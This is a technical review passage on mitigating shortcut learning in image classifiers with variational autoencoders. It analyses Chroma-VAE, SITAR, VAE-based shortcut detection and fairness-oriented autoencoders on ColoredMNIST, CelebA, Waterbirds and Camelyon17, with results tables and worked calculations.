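Chroma-VAE reached 72.4% accuracy on ColoredMNIST images where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. This is close to the 75% ceiling for shape alone and far above the 10.3% that Pal and colleagues list for ERM. Its accuracy with the usual colours was almost the same, at 72.5%, so $g_2$ seems to have hardly used colour.

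For this result, $g_2$ was a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier, which gives a new code the majority label among the $k$ closest training codes. Yang and colleagues set $k=\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training images, so a dataset the size of MNIST gives more than 200 neighbours. Using this many neighbours helps because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. A single neighbour with the right shape would have the same final label as the test image only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. The majority label among many such neighbours is the one that usually goes with the shape, which is right 75% of the time.

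Two harder tests removed every minority example from the training data, so the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. For CelebA hair colour, this left only blond women and non-blond men. Chroma-VAE reached a worst-group accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 29.4% for ERM and 28.3% for JTT. In this version of Dominoes, each image stacked a digit, the shortcut, with a FashionMNIST clothing item, the core feature. Chroma-VAE reached 73.8%, compared with 0.61% for ERM, which relied almost entirely on the digit.

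The worst-group accuracy of 54.4% on CelebA is far better than that of a classifier that follows the shortcut, but it is close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Average accuracy was 82.0%. On a second CelebA task, predicting whether annotators had marked a face as attractive when smiling was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 53.1% and average accuracy was 66.9%.

On chest X-rays, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, while average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Random guessing between two diagnoses would have achieved most of that gain, since it would have raised worst-group accuracy to 50%. The worst group can make up at most about 17% of the average (15.0/89.7), because the baseline classifier got 15.0% of all images wrong and 89.7% of that group wrong. Chroma-VAE therefore helped a small group and lost accuracy on many of the other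 patients. It removed most of the difference between groups, but the remaining classifier was too weak to be useful for diagnosis.

### Why a stronger correlation helps

Chroma-VAE works better when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label than when the correlation is weaker. A perfect correlation is usually the hardest case for mitigation methods, because the shortcut fails on no training example. With a perfect shortcut, $g_1$ can reduce its loss to zero using the shortcut alone, after which the classification loss no longer pushes the encoder to put the core feature into $z_1$. With a weaker shortcut, the core feature would help $g_1$ on the examples where the shortcut is wrong, so the loss would favor encoding it in $z_1$ too.

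The size of this incentive can be calculated for ColoredMNIST. The table gives the lowest average cross-entropy that $g_1$ could reach from colour alone and from colour and shape together, depending on how often colour agrees with the label. Shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every case.

| Colour agrees with label | Lowest loss, colour only | Lowest loss, colour and shape | Gain from adding shape |
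|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

When the agreement between colour and label falls from 90% to 75%, the benefit of storing shape in $z_1$ doubles. At 75%, colour and shape predict the label equally well, and colour's only remaining advantage is that it takes less room. Limiting the size of $z_1$ therefore becomes more important as the correlation weakens.

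Conversely, JTT needs minority examples among its first model's mistakes. If the training set contains no blond men and no women with dark hair, every mistake is an unusual example from a majority group, and giving these mistakes more weight does not teach the second model to ignore gender. Consistent with this, JTT did no better than ERM on CelebA in tests by Yang and colleagues. Pal and colleagues later ran both methods without minority examples and measured 26.3% for JTT against 27.5% for ERM on CelebA hair colour, and 18.8% against 23.9% on Waterbirds.

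Tests of this kind therefore suit Chroma-VAE unusually well. The ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA do contain minority examples, which JTT can use and which also encourage $g_1$ to store the core feature. A lead over JTT in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a lead in the other.

### Dependence on nearest neighbours

Pal and colleagues dispute that any kind of classifier can serve as the second one. Most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared when they replaced kNN with logistic regression or a small neural network, which could recover the scaled-down shortcut in $z_2$. kNN depends on distances between codes, to which a small-scale feature contributes little, but the other two classifiers can multiply that feature by a large weight.

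To see the difference, suppose $z_2$ has one core dimension, which is usually positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and one shortcut dimension, which is 5 for water and −5 for land. The training set has three waterbirds on water and three landbirds on land. The test image is a waterbird on land with the code (2.5, −5). The last column gives the distance from the test code to each training code after the shortcut dimension has shrunk to a tenth, so that water is 0.5 and land is −0.5.

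| Training image | Core | Shortcut | Distance to test image | Distance after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 5 | 10.01 | 1.12 |
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 5 | 10.01 | 1.12 |
| Waterbird on water | −1 | 5 | 10.59 | 3.64 |
| Landbird on land | 1 | −5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Landbird on land | −3 | −5 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Before shrinking, the three nearest neighbours are all landbirds, so kNN with $k=3$ gives the wrong answer. Afterwards, two of the three are waterbirds, so it gives the right one.

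Suppose we fit a linear classifier by least squares, with target +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The core dimension has the wrong sign for two of the six training images, while the shortcut has the right sign for all six. The best fit gives the core dimension a weight of 0 and the shortcut a weight of 0.2, which reproduces all six targets exactly. After the shortcut is shrunk, its best weight is 2, and every prediction stays the same. The test image gets a score of −1 both times, so the classifier classifies it as a landbird. The first layer of a neural network can compensate for the shrinking in the same way.

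The KL term helps to explain why a small trace of the shortcut can survive. Suppose a dimension of $z_2$ has variance 1 and a mean of +0.1 for red digits and −0.1 for green ones. This trace adds $0.1^2/2=0.005$ to the loss, whereas a mean of ±2 would add 2, or 400 times as much. Because the penalty falls with the square of the signal, it strongly favours shrinking a second copy of the colour but gives almost no incentive to remove the last of it. If the final classifier takes the means of the codes as input, without the VAE's random noise, ±0.1 identifies the colour as reliably as ±2.

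Regularization and feature scaling can also matter, besides the choice of classifier. A strong penalty on large weights would make it harder for logistic regression to enlarge the shortcut again, which could preserve some of the robustness. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance, a common step before kNN, could bring the shortcut back to full size and make kNN fail too.

Pal and colleagues propose a competing method, which makes the classifier insensitive to the shortcut instead of splitting the code, and they give no accuracies for Chroma-VAE with logistic regression or a small network. It is therefore uncertain how much robustness is lost, and the amount may differ between datasets. However, the loss function gives no reason to expect that the shortcut is completely removed from $z_2$. Given some images with group labels, one could test for a trace of it by training a linear classifier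 to predict the spurious attribute from $z_2$.

### Retests on Waterbirds and Camelyon17

Pal and colleagues also ran Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, two datasets with less compact shortcuts. They used images of 64 × 64 pixels and removed all minority examples from the Waterbirds training set. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and its spurious feature is the hospital, which can be identified from subtle differences in staining and scanner calibration.

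| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.8 | 23.9 | 95.6 | 81.6 |
| JTT | 62.3 | 18.8 | 94.7 | 81.8 |
| Chroma-VAE | 70.5 | 11.2 | 82.6 | 74.5 |

On Waterbirds, Chroma-VAE had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Reliance on the background can't fully explain the low worst-group accuracy. The test set contains 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. If the worst group, at 11.2%, had been a landbird group, average accuracy could not have exceeded 65.4%, even with every other image classified correctly. The average was 70.5%, so the worst group was a waterbird group, and Chroma-VAE classified at least about half of the landbirds on water correctly.

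A classifier that labeled every image a landbird would score 77.8% on average and 0% on the worst group. Chroma-VAE's results lean toward this pattern, and landbirds make up more than three-quarters of its training images. The split may have removed some of the background cue, but the most likely explanation is that $z_2$ held too little usable information about the bird, so the final classifier often predicted the more common class.

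On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy fell by 14.0 points from the training hospitals to the new ones, while Chroma-VAE's fell by only 8.2. But Chroma-VAE scored 13 points below ERM at the training hospitals and 7 points below it at the new ones. ERM's 81.6% accuracy at the new hospitals means that much of what an ordinary classifier learns from these labels is real information about tumours. A classifier on $z_1$ would tend to learn the same information, which Chroma-VAE then discards.

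Pal and colleagues do not state which classifier they used on $z_2$ when they retested Chroma-VAE, and the method is sensitive to the sizes of the two parts, so better settings might have given better results. Their CelebA figures for Chroma-VAE are identical to those of Yang and colleagues and show no variation between runs, which suggests that Pal and colleagues copied them. The evidence of success on CelebA therefore still comes from the original experiments.

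### The requirement that the shortcut be compact

Chroma-VAE's results depend on the shortcut being the feature that most lowers the label loss within the limited space of $z_1$, because the method discards whichever feature does so. If the core feature is easier to encode, the method discards it and trains the final classifier on the shortcut. Suppose the task on ColoredMNIST were to name the colour, with the digit's shape as the spurious feature. The same procedure would then encode the colour in $z_1$ and discard it, even though the label depends on it. Pal and colleagues add that the method fails when the data contain no shortcut, since $g_1$ then has only core features to learn from.

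Discarding $z_1$ removes the shortcut only if the whole spurious feature is compact, including the parts that the classifier doesn't need. Once $z_1$ encodes that a digit is red, there is nothing more about its colour to store. A Waterbirds background also gives the classifier one useful bit, water or land, but the decoder needs far more information to reconstruct it, such as where the bamboo stands, how dark the forest is and where the shoreline runs. A small $z_1$ can't hold all of this, so most of it goes into $z_2$, where $g_2$ can use details such as the bamboo to infer that the background is land, even though $z_1$ has been discarded.

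Gender in CelebA lies between these cases, because face shape, make-up and hair length all reveal it. Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was also between its results on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues named the backgrounds of Waterbirds as a likely failure case, and also noted that VAEs have limited ability to model complex images. A better VAE might preserve more of the bird in $z_2$, but it would also preserve more of the bamboo in the background.

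## Keeping the shortcut in the representation but making the classifier insensitive to it

Chroma-VAE works only if nearly all of the shortcut ends up in the part of the latent code that it discards. Another option is to give the classifier the whole code, including the shortcut, and train it so that its output barely changes when the shortcut changes. This requires knowing which latent dimensions encode the shortcut.

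### Finding the shortcut dimensions

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, describe a procedure that leaves the final decision to a person:

1. Train a β-VAE on the images.
2. Encode every image and keep the mean of its code.
3. Rank the latent dimensions by how well each one predicts the label.
4. Take the code of one image, move a high-ranking dimension from the lowest to the highest value found in the dataset, and decode the results.
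5. Have a person look at what changes and judge whether it is a legitimate feature of the class or a shortcut.

They ranked the dimensions in two ways. The first uses the Wasserstein distance between classes, which is roughly how far one class's values would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other. With more than two classes, they used the largest distance between any pair. For the second, they fitted a linear classifier to the frozen codes and summed the absolute weights it gave each dimension.

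| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance between classes | Rank by classifier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | Position of the patient | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Real and fake speech (ASVspoof) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
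| CelebA hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

A person therefore had to look at no more than three dimensions per dataset. However, five of the six shortcuts were already known, which makes them easier to recognise in a row of blurry reconstructions. The previously unknown one was in a dataset of 2,533 lemon photographs. Moving one dimension changed the size of the lemon in the frame, and the real photographs with extreme values in that dimension confirmed that most bad lemons were photographed close up and most good ones from further away.

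The method can also reveal shortcuts that have no fixed place in the image. Müller and colleagues made heatmaps of the regions that an ordinary CelebA classifier used to predict hair colour. The heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, which all look reasonable for that task, so they did not show that the classifier relied on gender. Moving the relevant VAE dimension, however, visibly changed a face from male to female.

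In the chest X-rays, changing the dimension that made the patient appear closer to the scanner also changed the appearance of the lungs. A person can still spot the shortcut in such a mixed dimension, but deleting the dimension would also remove diagnostic information. Müller and colleagues argue that human judgement is unavoidable in any case, because a statistical link between a feature and the label is not enough to tell whether the link is valid. They only detect shortcuts and do not train a robust classifier.

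### How SITAR turns the score into a penalty

Pal and colleagues leave out the person. Their method, SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization), first appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026. It treats a high correlation with the label as the sign of a shortcut and trains the classifier to respond less to the dimensions that have it. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

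1. A β-VAE encodes each image as a mean $\mu$ and a variance, and draws a code $z$.
2. Each dimension $j$ gets a score equal to its absolute correlation with the label, $v_j=|\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j,y)|$.
3. Each dimension receives Gaussian noise in proportion to its score, $\bar z_j=z_j+\alpha v_j e_j$, where $e_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength.
4. The encoder, the decoder and a small classifier $f$ together minimise

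$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}+\ell\big(f(\bar z),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert f(z)-f(\bar z)\big\rVert^2.$$

The cross-entropy $\ell$ rewards correct predictions from the noisy code. The last term, the consistency penalty, discourages differences between the outputs for the clean and the noisy code. Training treats the scores as constants, so the encoder can't lower them by following their gradient. At test time the classifier uses the mean of the code, without noise.

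The correlation in step 2 measures only linear relationships. If one class had middling values in some dimension and the other had very high and very low values, the dimension would predict the label well, but its correlation with the label would be close to zero. The Wasserstein ranking of Müller and colleagues would detect such a dimension.

A code with a single dimension shows why the noise acts as a penalty on the classifier's slope. For small $\alpha$, a straight line approximates the change in the output:

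$$f(z+\alpha v e)-f(z)\approx \alpha v e\,f'(z).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise, with $\mathbb{E}[e^2]=1$, gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z+\alpha ve)-f(z))^2\big]\approx\lambda\alpha^2v^2f'(z)^2.$$

The penalty is thus proportional to the square of the classifier's slope and to the square of the score. For the same slope, the penalty is 64 times as large along a dimension with score 0.8 as along one with score 0.1. With several dimensions, the noise in each is independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each dimension.

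The cross-entropy on the noisy code also penalizes the classifier's slope, but much less. For two classes and a classifier that is close to linear around $z$, this penalty is $\tfrac12\alpha^2v^2\,p(1-p)\,f'(z)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4, the penalty is at most $\tfrac18\alpha^2v^2f'(z)^2$, whereas Pal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 or 50. Accordingly, when they set $\lambda$ to 0 on ColoredMNIST and kept the noise, the classifier behaved like one trained with ERM.

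### Results on ColoredMNIST

On the usual version of ColoredMNIST, Pal and colleagues first trained a β-VAE without labels to test whether the score could identify colour. Among its ten dimensions, the highest correlation with the label was about 0.72, and varying that dimension changed the digit's colour but largely preserved its shape. SITAR reached 72.5% accuracy on images with reversed colours and Chroma-VAE reached 72.4%, both close to the 75% maximum for a classifier that uses only shape.

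Giving every dimension the same amount of noise left accuracy near that of ERM, so the improvement depends on how the noise is distributed across dimensions. The derivation is only a rough guide to this experiment, though, because with $\alpha=1$ the noise on the colour dimension had a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 1 for the prior, which is enough to hide much of the colour outright.

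The revised paper tests four strengths of the link between colour and label. When colour predicted every training label, SITAR scored 70.3% on the reversed test images, while ERM, JTT and LfF, with no minority examples to learn from, all scored 0%. When colour carried no information about the label, using SITAR as a precaution would have lowered accuracy on images like those in training from 74.4% with ERM to 68.8%. Without a shortcut, the dimensions most correlated with the label are those that encode the digit, so SITAR adds the most noise to them.

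### Results on photographs and tissue images

For CelebA and Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues used the conditions of their Chroma-VAE retests, with small images and no minority examples in training.

| Method | CelebA hair colour, average | CelebA hair colour, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 27.5 | 56.8 | 23.9 |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.0 | 54.4 | 70.5 | 11.2 |
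| SITAR | 81.1 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 31.0 |

SITAR has the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but on Waterbirds it is still well below the 50% that random guessing, which ignores the background, would achieve. SITAR therefore evidently did not make its classifier insensitive to the background. On a second CelebA task, predicting attractiveness with smiling as the shortcut, SITAR almost closed the gap between groups, but its accuracy was only 61.0% on the worst group and 63.6% on average.

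The settings for these experiments differ so much that SITAR is hardly the same intervention on each dataset. By the derivation above, the penalty per unit of squared slope is $\lambda\alpha^2$ times the squared score.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |

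The penalty on Waterbirds is 10,000 times weaker than on ColoredMNIST, so part of the seven-point gain over ERM may come from training a classifier together with a VAE rather than from the noise. Separating the two effects would require testing the same VAE classifier without noise. These settings also seem hard to find without group labels. Pal and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy on validation images that also contained no minority examples, and this criterion does not favor models that ignore the shortcut.

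In a further experiment, Pal and colleagues put the β-VAE on top of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained the two together. The VAE compressed the network's features, rather than pixels, into 512 dimensions, and the training data kept its minority examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 87.3%, from 31.0% with pixels. Most of that improvement must come from the pretrained features, the larger images and the minority examples. JTT had all three too, and it reached 86.7% without an autoencoder. If waterbirds on land were the worst group for both methods, the difference between them would be about four of 642 test images. Pal and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from the original papers. They selected their own models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so this version of SITAR needs group labels for validation, though not for training.

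On Camelyon17, SITAR scored 83.3 ± 2.1% at new hospitals and ERM scored 81.6 ± 0.6%. Pal and colleagues call the advantage clear and significant, but the gap is smaller than the spread of SITAR's own results. The experiment does show that SITAR can nearly match ERM at the training hospitals, where it scored 95.4% against ERM's 95.6%.

### When the core feature has the higher score

SITAR assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. This holds on ColoredMNIST by construction. If both classes are equally common, a binary feature that agrees with the label a fraction $p$ of the time has a correlation of $2p-1$ with it. This correlation is 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for the digit's shape.

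*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) provides some evidence of a link between correlation and shortcut learning. In its experiments, a shortcut became easier for the network to pick up as its correlation with the label increased. But this compares a shortcut with less correlated versions of itself, whereas SITAR has to tell a shortcut from a core feature. The two rankings of Müller and colleagues are less encouraging on that point, because colour was the only shortcut that came first in both. On Waterbirds and CelebA, some other dimension always predicted the label better than the one identified as the shortcut. Those dimensions may have held core features or further traces of the shortcut, and their scores don't show which.

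Networks can also rely on a shortcut that predicts the label less well than the core feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial datasets that vary how well each feature predicts the label separately from how easily a network can extract it. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, small networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if its signal was 64 times as strong. ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. It relied too much on the colour of the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. Amplifying a signal does not change its correlation, so the score does not measure the ease of extraction that led networks to rely on these shortcuts.

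A small calculation shows what SITAR's penalty would do in such a case. Let the label, the core feature $x_c$ and the shortcut $x_s$ each take the values +1 and −1, with the two features independent within each class and one latent dimension for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier is linear, with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, and minimises the average squared error plus the slope penalty:

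$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_cx_c-w_sx_s)^2\big]+\lambda\alpha^2\big(v_c^2w_c^2+v_s^2w_s^2\big).$$

Whenever the features disagree, the prediction follows the feature with the larger weight. The table uses $\lambda\alpha^2=10$, the ColoredMNIST setting. "Reversed" means the shortcut is now wrong as often as it used to be right.

| | ColoredMNIST | More reliable core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature agrees with label | 75% | 90% |
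| Shortcut agrees with label | 90% | 85% |
| Scores, core and shortcut | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.7 |
| Weights without penalty, core and shortcut | 0.21 and 0.71 | 0.59 and 0.37 |
| Accuracy without penalty, usual and reversed | 90% and 10% | 90% and 90% |
| Weights with penalty, core and shortcut | 0.13 and 0.10 | 0.100 and 0.109 |
| Accuracy with penalty, usual and reversed | 75% and 75% | 85% and 15% |

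In the ColoredMNIST column, the penalty makes the classifier switch from colour to shape. In the other column, the core feature has the higher score and receives more noise, and the penalty turns a correct classifier into one that follows the shortcut. As the penalty grows, the weights approach the ratio $1/v_c$ to $1/v_s$, so the feature with the lower correlation always ends up with the larger weight, and SITAR helps when that is the core feature.

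The example gives each feature one dimension. In practice a VAE may spread a complicated core feature over several dimensions, each of which then gets a lower score. SITAR depends on this happening on Waterbirds, where the label is the type of bird and a dimension that encoded it perfectly would have a correlation of 1. The background's correlation with the label is 0.87 in the ordinary training set, and 1 when the minority examples are missing. If a VAE were good enough to encode the bird's type in one dimension, SITAR would add at least as much noise to the bird as to the background.

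Correlated factors may also be encoded in the same dimension, as Träuble and colleagues found for size and viewing angle. If one dimension of a Waterbirds code changed bird and background together, it would have a very high score, and making the classifier insensitive to it would suppress both. This could explain some of SITAR's weak performance when there are no minority examples, so that bird and background are perfectly correlated.

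### Opposite findings on β

SITAR and Chroma-VAE respond in opposite ways to $\beta$, the weight on the KL term. Pal and colleagues found that SITAR's accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10% when $\beta$ was well below 1, and rose towards the 75% ceiling from about 1 upwards. Yang and colleagues found that Chroma-VAE did best with $\beta$ near 1 and got worse as it increased:

| $\beta$ in Chroma-VAE | Accuracy, colour agrees 90% | Accuracy, colour agrees 10% |
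|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

In Yang and colleagues' results, accuracy falls to random guessing on images both with and without reversed colours. They suggest that colour and digit cannot be disentangled because both correlate with the label, and hence with each other. This explanation fits poorly, because colour leaking into the part of the code used for the final prediction would have lowered accuracy mainly on the images with reversed colours. More likely, the strong KL term made the code lose the shape of the digit. Müller and colleagues guard against this loss when tuning their own VAEs by choosing the largest $\beta$ at which every dimension still varies about as much as the prior, which gave values from 1.25 for speech to 10 for CelebA.

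SITAR fails differently at low $\beta$, where its 10% is the score of a classifier that follows colour. Chroma-VAE only requires colour and shape to be in different blocks of dimensions of the code, and how the features mix within a block matters little. SITAR scores each dimension separately, so colour has to line up with one of them. Pal and colleagues report that at low $\beta$ the correlation was spread over many dimensions instead of peaking at one, and they conclude that SITAR requires disentanglement.

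A weak KL term could also make SITAR fail without any entanglement. The classifier's loss also trains the encoder, which can make the penalty ineffective by changing the scale of the code. If the encoder doubles the values in the colour dimension, the score stays the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The classifier can then halve its slope and make the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. Copying the colour into several dimensions has a similar effect, since the classifier can use a small slope along each. The KL term penalises both changes, but very little when $\beta$ is small. Chroma-VAE adds no noise of fixed size that a larger code could make negligible, which would explain why it still worked at $\beta=0.5$.

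The values of $\beta$ may not be comparable between the two papers. $\beta$ weighs the KL term against the reconstruction error, so its effect depends on how one measures that error. Pal and colleagues write it as a sum over pixels in their algorithm but describe it as a per-pixel mean in their implementation details. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, the two differ by a factor of 12,288. The codes also differ in size, with 10 dimensions in SITAR and 32 in Chroma-VAE. The results hardly conflict for $\beta$ between 1 and 5, since SITAR worked at 2, its standard setting, and Chroma-VAE lost only about two points at 5. It is still unclear whether SITAR fails at low $\beta$ because of entanglement or because the encoder stretches the code. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before adding the noise would prevent the stretching, so if SITAR still failed at low $\beta$, entanglement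 would be the more likely cause.

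## Separating core from spurious features with labels for the spurious attribute

Chroma-VAE and SITAR must infer which feature is the shortcut, and their ways of doing so work poorly on Waterbirds. Labels for the spurious attribute remove the need for this inference. If every training image is labeled with its background, one part of the latent code can be trained to predict the bird and another part to predict the background. A penalty on statistical dependence between the two parts makes the encoder less likely to store the background in both, and the final classifier uses only the part trained to predict the bird.

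An example's class label and attribute label together identify its group, so these methods need the same annotations as Group DRO. ERM is therefore too weak a baseline for them.

### Early designs and their penalties

The approach began in fairness research, where the attribute is typically age or gender and predictions should not depend on it. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, built a VAE whose decoder receives the attribute $a$ as a separate input next to the code $z$. Since the decoder already knows $a$, the encoder gains little by storing it. In simplified form, training minimises

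$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}+\alpha\,\ell\big(g(z),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\mid a=0]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(z)\mid a=1]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is a classifier for the label $y$ and $\psi(z)$ is a long list of statistics of the code. The last term, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the averages of these statistics between the two attribute values. With a rich enough list, it is zero only if the codes have the same distribution for both values.

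Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty because supplying the attribute as a separate input is not enough to keep it out of the encoding when it correlates with the label. Storing the attribute then lowers the label loss. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) gives the same reason for keeping such a penalty. Without the label loss, the encoder may instead leave out core features. On Waterbirds, a water background comes with a waterbird 85% of the time, so when the decoder is given the background, storing the type of bird in the encoding improves reconstruction less.

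The method worked best where attribute and label were unrelated. In the Extended Yale B collection, the 190 training images show 38 people under five lighting directions. Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% on the raw images to 84.6% on the code. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the lighting fell from 96.1% to 56.5%, still far above the 20% expected from random guessing. On census data where age correlated with income, an older clustering method predicted income better and discriminated less than this method, although its code held more information about age.

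*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) argues that the MMD penalty is hard to extend to attributes that are continuous or have more than two values. But Louizos and colleagues applied the penalty to the five lighting directions by comparing the codes for each direction with the codes for all of them, so the objection applies mainly to continuous attributes.

Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, dropped the attribute labels. Their encoder splits the code into $e_1$, which a classifier uses to predict the label, and $e_2$. The decoder receives $e_2$ intact but only a noisy copy of $e_1$, so anything that matters for reconstruction but not for the label is safer in $e_2$. Two further networks, the adversaries, try to predict each part from the other, and the encoder learns to make them fail. The full loss is

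$$\mathcal{L}=100\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}},$$

where the terms measure the error in predicting the label, the error in reconstructing the image, and the adversaries' success. On Extended Yale B this method named the person with 95% accuracy, and a classifier could recover the lighting from $e_1$ only 24% of the time.

The design assumes that the label is independent of everything the classifier should ignore, but a spurious feature is correlated with the label. The background of a Waterbirds image, for example, helps predict the label, so training with the label loss would encode it in $e_1$. Chroma-VAE discards the corresponding part of its code for this reason. Jaiswal and colleagues say that their method is not meant for data with this kind of bias, and that handling known biases would require labels for them.

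The flexibly fair VAE (FFVAE) of Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, returns to attribute labels and allows several attributes at once. Its code consists of a general part $z$ and one dimension $b_j$ for each attribute $a_j$. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,b)+\alpha\log p(a\mid b)\big]+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\Vert\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z,b\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z,b)\big).$$

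The expectation covers reconstruction and the prediction of each attribute from its own dimension. The term with weight $\gamma$ is the total correlation, which measures how far the parts of the code are from independent across the dataset. To estimate it, Creager and colleagues shuffle each part separately among the images of a batch and train an adversary to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If a strong adversary can't do better than chance, the parts are independent. To get a classifier that ignores attribute $j$, a user can later delete $b_j$ and train on the rest of the code.

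Creager and colleagues measured success by demographic parity, which requires a classifier to predict the positive class equally often for each attribute value. On artificial images in which an object's shape correlated with its horizontal position, FFVAE predicted the position with almost no gap in positive predictions between shapes and little loss of accuracy. β-VAE and FactorVAE, which penalises total correlation but uses no attribute labels, narrowed the gap by at most about 0.05.

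The adversarial estimate did not scale to the CelebA photographs, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a direct but biased one. When they predicted heavy make-up while ignoring gender, glasses or chubbiness, FFVAE did better than the β-VAE for many subgroups, but it produced no solution with a small gap for some of them.

Both fairness papers also report that results depend on whether the final classifier receives a random draw from the code or its mean. Louizos and colleagues found that the noise of random draws helped to hide the attribute. Creager and colleagues found that means gave higher accuracy but a much larger gap. Both results would be expected if the penalties left a faint trace of the attribute, like the trace of colour in Chroma-VAE, and the noise hid it. A low dependence penalty during training therefore does not show that the attribute has been removed.

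### Why independence conflicts with biased data

In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between label and background follows from the sizes of the four groups:

$$\frac{3498\cdot1057-184\cdot56}{\sqrt{3682\cdot1113\cdot3554\cdot1241}}\approx0.87,$$

where the numbers under the root are the totals for landbirds, waterbirds, land and water. A code that identifies every bird correctly has the same correlation with the background, even if it contains no information about a single background pixel. It cannot be independent of the background in this dataset.

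On the Waterbirds dataset, a strict independence penalty would remove nearly all useful information about the bird along with the background. In the training set, waterbirds make up 85.2% of the images with water but only 1.6% of those with land. A classifier that uses a code independent of the background has to predict "waterbird" equally often on both. Its accuracy is highest when that rate is 1.6%, and it then misses at least 1,037 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Its training accuracy therefore can't exceed 78.4%, compared with 76.8% for labelling every image a landbird.

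The experiment with shapes and positions shows signs of the same conflict. Creager and colleagues found that an object's shape was harder to predict from the FFVAE code with the shape dimension removed than from the true values of the other factors. A code that kept all the information about those factors would contain at least as much information about shape as they do. Unless the classifier in this test was too weak, the encoder had discarded some of the information that position shares with shape.

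Penalties on total correlation have also done badly without attribute labels. Träuble and colleagues tested six methods, including two that use this penalty (FactorVAE and β-TCVAE), and the methods failed to separate correlated factors. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that even labels for every factor do not solve the problem if the loss still enforces independence. The paper proposes enforcing independence only among examples with the same value of a factor, which is called conditional independence. For Waterbirds, this would mean that among landbirds, the bird part of the code should have the same distribution over land and over water. A perfect bird code meets this condition even in the biased training set.

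Funke and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a problem with an exact solution. Two factors have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data, and a linear model estimates both from noisy measurements. The table shows the share of the factors' variance that the estimates explain.

| Loss | Training, correlation 0.8 | Test, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
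| With a demand for independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With a demand for conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

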